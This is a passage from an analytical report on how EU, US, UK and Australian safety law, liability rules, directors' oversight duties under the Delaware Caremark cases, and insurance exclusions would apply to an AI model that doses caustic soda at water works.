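| The pump as a machine | Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027, mainly binding the manufacturer | No federal approval before sale; workplace rules bind the employer |
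| The treated water | Drinking Water Directive, including a risk assessment of the supply system by January 2029 | Safe Drinking Water Act and state rules |
| Staff who handle caustic soda | Employer must assess and reduce the risks | OSHA's general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards |
| Intruders | NIS2, a cybersecurity directive | Five-yearly risk assessment for systems serving more than 3,300 people |
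| The move from advice to direct control | No EU-wide approval; a member state may require one | No federal approval; a state may require one |

The US risk assessment comes closest to covering the whole chain, because by law it must include automated systems as well as the storage and handling of chemicals. But the company writes the assessment itself and only certifies to the Environmental Protection Agency that it has done so. OSHA's general duty protects employees. Federal OSHA does not cover the staff of city-owned water works, although some state programmes do.

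The rules on the water itself are weaker than they look. EU law sets a pH (acidity) range of 6.5 to 9.5 for drinking water but treats it as an indicator, so a reading outside the range obliges the authorities to consider whether there is a health risk. The US federal range of 6.5 to 8.5 is a recommendation. States can set binding values for water companies that adjust acidity to stop pipes from corroding, a common reason to add caustic soda, but these values mainly serve to keep lead and copper out of the water.

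Some American regulators do address automatic operation. A board representing ten states and Ontario publishes design standards that include a policy on unattended plants treating river and lake water. The board expects these plants to have automatic alarms and shutdowns for critical faults, and tests to show that they work. For the dosing model, this policy may matter more than any rule or guidance written about AI. It is not federal law, but a state can make it a condition of approving a plant.

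### Does existing safety law suffice?

One side argues that safety law already holds companies responsible for results. Supplying dangerous water is unlawful whether an operator, a formula or a learned model chose the dose. Laws that regulate results also keep working as technology changes. The 15-minute test for the grid applies to technology that its drafters never considered, whereas the EU had to amend the AI Act before most of its high-risk duties had begun. A second set of rules can also keep engineers busy with paperwork when they could be testing the safety trip.

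The opposing argument is that many safety rules assume fixed software with a complete specification. Engineers test the software against that specification and test it again after any change. A learned dosing model has no complete specification, and if it drifts, there is no software change to trigger a new review. The European Union takes this side in the Omnibus, which lists unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness among the risks that product law does not address by itself. Even for machinery, the EU moved the AI requirements to another law instead of dropping them.

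Rules about results avoid this problem only if someone checks the results often enough. US water companies that adjust acidity to control corrosion generally have to sample the water leaving the plant at least every two weeks. Take the badly designed model from earlier, which overdosed customers for one hour a day. A sample taken at a random time has a 1 in 24 chance of falling in that hour. The chance that all 26 samples in a year miss it is:

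(23 ÷ 24)²⁶ ≈ 33%

Many plants also measure acidity continuously, which would reveal the overdose on the first day. Legally requiring this, along with a separate sensor that automatically shuts off the pump, would protect customers whether a person or software chose the dose, and regulators would not have to decide what counts as AI. None of the EU-wide or US federal rules in the table requires it.

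## When are the company and its directors liable, and who pays?

If the dosing model overdoses one of the 20 towns and burns several customers, those customers can claim compensation from the company. Shareholders can sue the directors over the company's losses from the accident. In some countries, prosecutors can also charge individual directors with a safety offence. These cases have different legal tests, so a director can win one and lose another.

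| Action | Who brings it | What they have to show | Who normally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Injured people, against the company or the maker of the AI | A defective product or a careless company | The company or the maker, and their liability insurers |
| Breach of directors' duty | The company, or shareholders on its behalf | In Delaware oversight cases, bad faith | The directors or their insurer |
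| Safety offence | A regulator or prosecutor | An uncontrolled risk and, in the UK, a director's neglect or consent | The offender, because insurance usually can't cover a fine |

### Compensation for the people harmed

In the United States, state law decides most injury claims, and juries can divide the blame between a person and a machine's maker. In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33 per cent responsible for compensatory damages of $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages:

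0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, but an appeal court could still reduce or reverse it. The jury blamed the driver for two-thirds of the harm but still held Tesla liable for selling a system that people could misuse in this way. A notice that "the operator remains responsible" would probably not protect the water company, or the vendor of its model, any better.

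The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes claims over software easier. It counts software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or from a cloud service. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

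Under the older rules, a maker could often avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale. The new directive removes that defence where the maker still controls the software and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of a needed safety update. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on the maker's liability. A substantial modification, even one that results from continued learning, counts as putting a new product into service. Freezing an old model may therefore keep it under the old rules, much as it does under the AI Act.

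The directive also deals with defects that are hard to prove. A burned customer could show the injury and an acidity reading, but couldn't explain why the model chose the dose. The customer would proceed in three steps:

1. The customer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the court can then order the company to disclose relevant records, such as the model's logs.
2. If the company doesn't produce them, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
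3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the customer has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut each presumption. It may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence. A flaw that a test in cold floodwater would have exposed was discoverable, even though no engineer chose how the learned model would respond to water it had not been tested in.

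Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for property they use solely for work, so a brewery with ruined tanks would need another legal basis. The water company may be liable both as the maker of a model it developed for its own use and as the producer of the water, which probably also counts as a product. If a vendor built the model, the company would have to recover its own losses largely through its contract with the vendor.

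### Delaware's duty of oversight

Two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts set the most influential rules on directors' duties. A shareholder who sues over an accident normally does so on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, so any money recovered goes to the company and not to the people who were hurt.

The duty of oversight is known as the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 ruling. The law firm note *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (Debevoise, 2026) describes two ways directors can breach it. They can fail to set up a reasonable system for bringing information to the board, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it or respond to its warnings. Lawyers call a sufficiently clear warning a red flag.

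Both require bad faith. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) explains that even gross negligence isn't enough, because the directors must know they are not doing their duty. A director who misreads a table on trip valves may be careless, but one who understands that the valves have gone untested for years, knows the law requires the tests, and agrees to skip them until a savings target is met comes much closer to bad faith. Delaware law lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith, and most Delaware companies do so.

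The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must also allege specific facts showing that the board can't be trusted to decide whether to pursue it, usually because a majority of the directors may be liable. They must do this before they can question any witness, so they rely mainly on minutes and other records that the company has to show them.

### Contaminated ice cream and the 737 MAX

Before 2019, almost all such suits ended at this stage. That year, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court revived a case against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose listeria-contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The company made a single product, so food safety was its central legal risk, yet its board allegedly had no committee to monitor food safety, according to Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards*.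 Management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. The shareholder said that the board's minutes for that year mentioned none of them (VanHofwegen, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case summary).

Blue Bell's directors defended themselves by pointing out that the company was subject to food regulations and that managers reported to the board on operations, but the court rejected both defenses. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) notes that complying with regulations on paper does not show that the board itself monitors safety. Managers decided whether their reports covered food safety, and the court held that a board can't leave a "mission critical" topic to management's discretion (JD Supra).

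The first Boeing case applied this reasoning to the 737 MAX crashes, in which the MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down. Shareholders sued over the billions of dollars Boeing lost. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, allowed the claim against the directors to proceed on both grounds. None of the board's five committees was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. The audit committee handled risk in general, but it never mentioned the MAX's safety from the aircraft's development to its grounding in 2019. A former director said that the board had no tools for overseeing safety.

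These were the shareholders' allegations, which a court takes as true at this stage, and the case never reached trial. The missing records still badly hurt the directors' defense. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) quotes the court as finding it reasonable to infer that helpful information missing from the company's documents "does not exist". The directors settled later that year for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

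### The first trial

Blue Bell's case took another seven years to reach trial. A committee of Blue Bell's board investigated, took over the claim, and in 2024 returned it to the estate of Jack Marchand, the shareholder who had brought it (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026)). The trial, the first on an oversight claim of this kind, began on 24 February 2026 and ended in late March.

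Blue Bell's vice president of operations testified that the company had found possible listeria in 2011, and that Paul Kruse, then the chief executive, had stopped further testing and sold the products (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026)). Kruse described monthly board meetings with detailed minutes and said that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports (Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026)). Both accounts could be true, because a board may meet every month without being told that testing was stopped.

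Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony had raised doubts about whether the company had a proper reporting system. Law firms' August 2026 reviews of oversight cases mentioned no judgment, so the case was probably still undecided five months after the trial. Delaware therefore has several rulings on what shareholders must allege, but little guidance on what evidence would prove those allegations.

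### The Boeing door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug came off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 at about 15,000 feet over Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, but eight people had minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed four bolts for a repair, and nobody had put them back or recorded their removal. A later federal audit alleged 97 failures to comply with regulations.

Shareholders sued again, and on 13 August 2026 Morgan Zurn, the judge from the 2021 case, dismissed the suit permanently. The shareholders argued this time that the board had ignored dozens of red flags in its own reports, rather than that it lacked a reporting system. Their complaint described the red flags across 95 pages. Zurn said that their argument risked turning thorough reporting "into evidence of disloyalty".

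According to Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, a red flag must reach the directors, show a clear need to act, and warn of misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. A report about a routine business risk doesn't count. Reports of inexperienced workers, defective parts and unfinished aircraft moving down the production line did not meet this test, although each of these problems could lead to a missing bolt.

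| | Blue Bell, 2019 ruling | Boeing, 2021 ruling | Boeing, 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee responsible for safety | None | None | A safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, and the audit committee |
| How safety reached the board | Managers chose whether to report it | No regular reports | On the agenda of every meeting |
| What the records showed | Minutes omitted ten listeria reports | The audit committee never discussed the MAX's safety | The risks and management's response to them |
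| Result | The suit continued | The suit continued, then settled | The court dismissed the suit |

Boeing's records helped its directors because they did more than list risks. Debevoise says they also recorded the diagnosis, the person responsible and the response. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon point out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that the board had even agreed to slow production to protect quality and safety.

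The ruling is hardest to accept on "stamping", in which workers certify a finished step and record which parts they have removed. Reports to the board in 2022 and 2023 had identified years of non-compliance with it, and the bolts went missing after an unrecorded removal. Zurn answered that management was working on the problem and telling the board how, even though compliance had not meaningfully improved. Directors who try to fix a problem and fail are therefore much less likely to be held liable than directors who never ask about it. That suits a law about loyalty, but it means a win in court is weak evidence that the aircraft, or the water, is safe.

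Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling changes the law. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, present it as an application of settled principles, but their firm represents Boeing and the directors. Yim and colleagues read it as taking a narrower view of liability than a 2025 decision about Regions Bank. In that case, the court let a claim continue because the board had allegedly taken a year and a half to stop an illegal practice while it planned how to replace the revenue. The court also held that several minor warnings could together amount to a red flag.

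### How the duty might apply to an AI controller

None of these rulings concerned AI, so applying them to the dosing model is an inference. The 737 MAX case is the closest, because MCAS was software that acted directly on a physical control. Safe water is at least as central to a water company as safe ice cream was to Blue Bell, so a Delaware court would probably expect the board to have its own regular source of information about the model and its safeguards. The same court might see a routine operating matter if the company were a bank whose only physical AI adjusts the heating.

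In the invented quarterly report, the trip at Site 12 has been bypassed. The directors would probably not be liable for an overdose six months later if they had asked who allowed the bypass, recorded the answer and checked the repair at their next meeting. If they knowingly break the law by leaving the trip off because the model is saving money, their position would resemble that of the Regions Bank directors. Colin Reeve's written refusals could also be important evidence, since they would show that the directors had received a specific warning.

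After the 2026 ruling, leaving bad news out of a report looks riskier than recording it, though some managers may worry that a candid report gives shareholders something to sue over. Debevoise notes that 2025 amendments to Delaware law also made formal board papers more important in these suits. A director's private phone call with Reeve may therefore do little to show that the board responded.

Directors have a stronger defense when the law was unclear than when they knew they were breaking it. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026) reports the dismissal of a suit against directors of the biotechnology company Illumina, who had completed a merger after receiving legal advice that an EU order against it was invalid. The EU's highest court later agreed with that advice. By analogy, a board that took proper advice on whether the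 dosing model is a "safety component" under the AI Act would probably not have acted in bad faith, even if its conclusion turned out to be wrong.

### Safety and cybersecurity law that reaches directors

Prosecutors have to prove less against a director under British workplace-safety law than shareholders do in Delaware. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public from the risks of their business, so far as is reasonably practicable. Under section 37, if a company commits an offence with a director's consent or connivance, or because of the director's neglect, the director is guilty too. The maximum penalty for most of these offences is two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

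The British neglect test can make directors liable for carelessness that Delaware's bad-faith rule would excuse. Suppose Helen Marsh assigned 20 sites to one operator without asking how long a correction takes. A Delaware court might well treat this as an honest mistake, while a British jury could find that the company's offence resulted from her neglect. The section covers senior managers with real power over the company's policy, so it would not make the operator liable for the staffing decision.

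Australia's model safety law, which New South Wales and most other states have adopted, goes further by giving directors and other senior officers a duty of their own. They must exercise due diligence, which includes understanding the hazards of the business, making sure it has the resources to control them, and verifying that it uses those resources. A court can convict an officer who fails to do this even if the company is never convicted. Since the duty covers everything the safety law requires of the business, it should extend to New South Wales's new rules on AI that allocates work. A director who reads the quarterly report but never has anyone check it against conditions at the plant could struggle to show due diligence.

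US law occasionally holds executives liable in a similar way. Kruse pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over Blue Bell's ice cream and paid a fine, in a criminal case separate from the shareholders' suit.

Article 20 of NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, gives directors duties that many water companies already have to plan for. Management bodies must approve the company's cybersecurity measures, oversee how it carries them out, and take training. Member states must ensure that management bodies can be held liable if the company breaks the directive's rules on managing cyber risk, but each state decides what that liability involves. For the most important organisations, such as large water suppliers, authorities can as a last resort seek to have a chief executive temporarily banned from managing the company.

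The directive covers system failures as well as attacks, so a board that approved the model's connection to the pumps without asking who else could use that connection might be liable under Article 20. The article would probably not apply if there was no intruder and the model worked as built but was wrong about the river.

### Which policy pays

Companies usually buy separate policies for injuries to outsiders, damage to their own property, cyber attacks, and claims against directors. An AI error can cause a loss that none of these policies covers.

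| Loss at the water works | Policy that would normally respond | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Caustic water burns customers | General liability | Exclusions for pollution or AI |
| A worker is burned | Workers' compensation or employers' liability | Usually small, because the law largely sets the cover |
| Caustic soda corrodes the company's pipes | Property | Exclusions for computer errors or gradual damage |
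| An intruder takes over the model | Cyber | Often pays to restore systems but not for injuries |
| Shareholders sue the directors | Directors' and officers' (D&O) | An AI exclusion, or a final finding of deliberate wrongdoing |

Some of these gaps are older than AI. The standard US general liability policy excludes many releases of pollutants from the company's own premises, and it counts alkalis such as caustic soda as pollutants. Some courts apply this exclusion only to traditional environmental pollution, so the company might still win coverage, but perhaps after years of litigation. Utilities' policies may also exclude injuries caused by a failure to supply enough water, unless sudden damage to equipment caused the failure. That exception wouldn't apply if the office assistant cancelled a pump run, because no equipment would have been damaged.

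Some London property insurance wordings exclude losses from errors in operating a computer system, unless those errors cause a fire or explosion. That exception would not apply to a wrong chemical dose that corrodes pipes.

Punitive damages, which made up $200 million of the $243 million Tesla verdict, are another gap in insurance cover. Florida, California and New York do not allow insurance to pay them for a company's own misconduct. New South Wales also prohibits insurance against fines under its safety law.

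Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance matters most in derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. Delaware lets the company pay its directors' legal costs in these suits but not the settlement, because the company would be paying itself. Insurers therefore fund most large settlements. Policies typically exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a final court finding, which gives both sides a reason to settle before there is one. Blue Bell's leaders went to trial without D&O insurance, and Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) treats the case as a warning about inadequate insurance. The company had tried to make its general liability insurers defend the suit, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that they didn't have to, because the shareholder was claiming for the company's losses and not for anyone's illness.

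### The AI exclusions of 2026

In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. Another applies only to harms such as defamation, and a third applies to policies that cover products and completed work.

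Verisk's definition covers systems that learn from data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code. The office assistant and the coding assistant clearly fit. Because US courts often read "arising out of" broadly, an insurer could refuse a claim over controller code that the coding assistant had drafted years before. The dosing model is harder to classify. An insurer could call each dose a response, while the company could reply that nobody describes a pump controller as generative AI. US courts generally interpret ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour.

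W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for D&O and professional liability policies in 2025. It applies to claims based on any use, deployment or development of AI, and specifically mentions inadequate AI policies and training. It could therefore leave directors uninsured against almost exactly the claim that shareholders would bring if the board had failed to oversee the dosing model.

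These exclusions are optional, so their publication doesn't show how many policies contain them. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover an injury that AI caused, just as it would cover one caused by a faulty valve.

### Are most boards underinsured?

This general claim is unproven. It combines two problems: insurance policies that don't cover AI accidents, and policies that cover them but pay too little. The new exclusions show that the first can happen, but not that it affects most boards. Testing the second would require comparing companies' policy limits with their plausible losses, and settlements alone can't do that. Bloomberg Law reports oversight settlements of $111 million at the drug distributor Cencora and $190 million at Meta, but both companies are very large, and most boards will never face a successful suit of this kind.

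Suppose a water company's general liability policy pays up to $40 million for each accident and $100 million a year, and an overdose at one site costs $30 million. If overdoses have separate causes, the policy can cover three in a year. But if a flaw in the AI model that all 20 sites share causes an overdose at every site, the bill is 20 × $30 million = $600 million, six times the annual limit.

| How the insurer counts the overdoses | Policy pays | Company pays |
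|---|---|---|
| One accident, because they share a cause | $40 million | $560 million |
| 20 accidents, one at each site | $100 million | $500 million |

Either way, the company is underinsured for the shared failure, though the same policy would have been enough when operators at 20 sites worked out their own doses. It could buy a higher limit, but introducing each new version at one site first may be cheaper, and it makes the $600 million loss less likely.

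To check its coverage, the company could describe one possible accident for each high-consequence system in its inventory and ask its insurers to state in writing which policy, if any, would pay. Their answers would apply only to the systems as described. If the company told an insurer that the dosing model only advises operators, and someone has since given the model write access, the insurer may argue that it never agreed to cover direct control.
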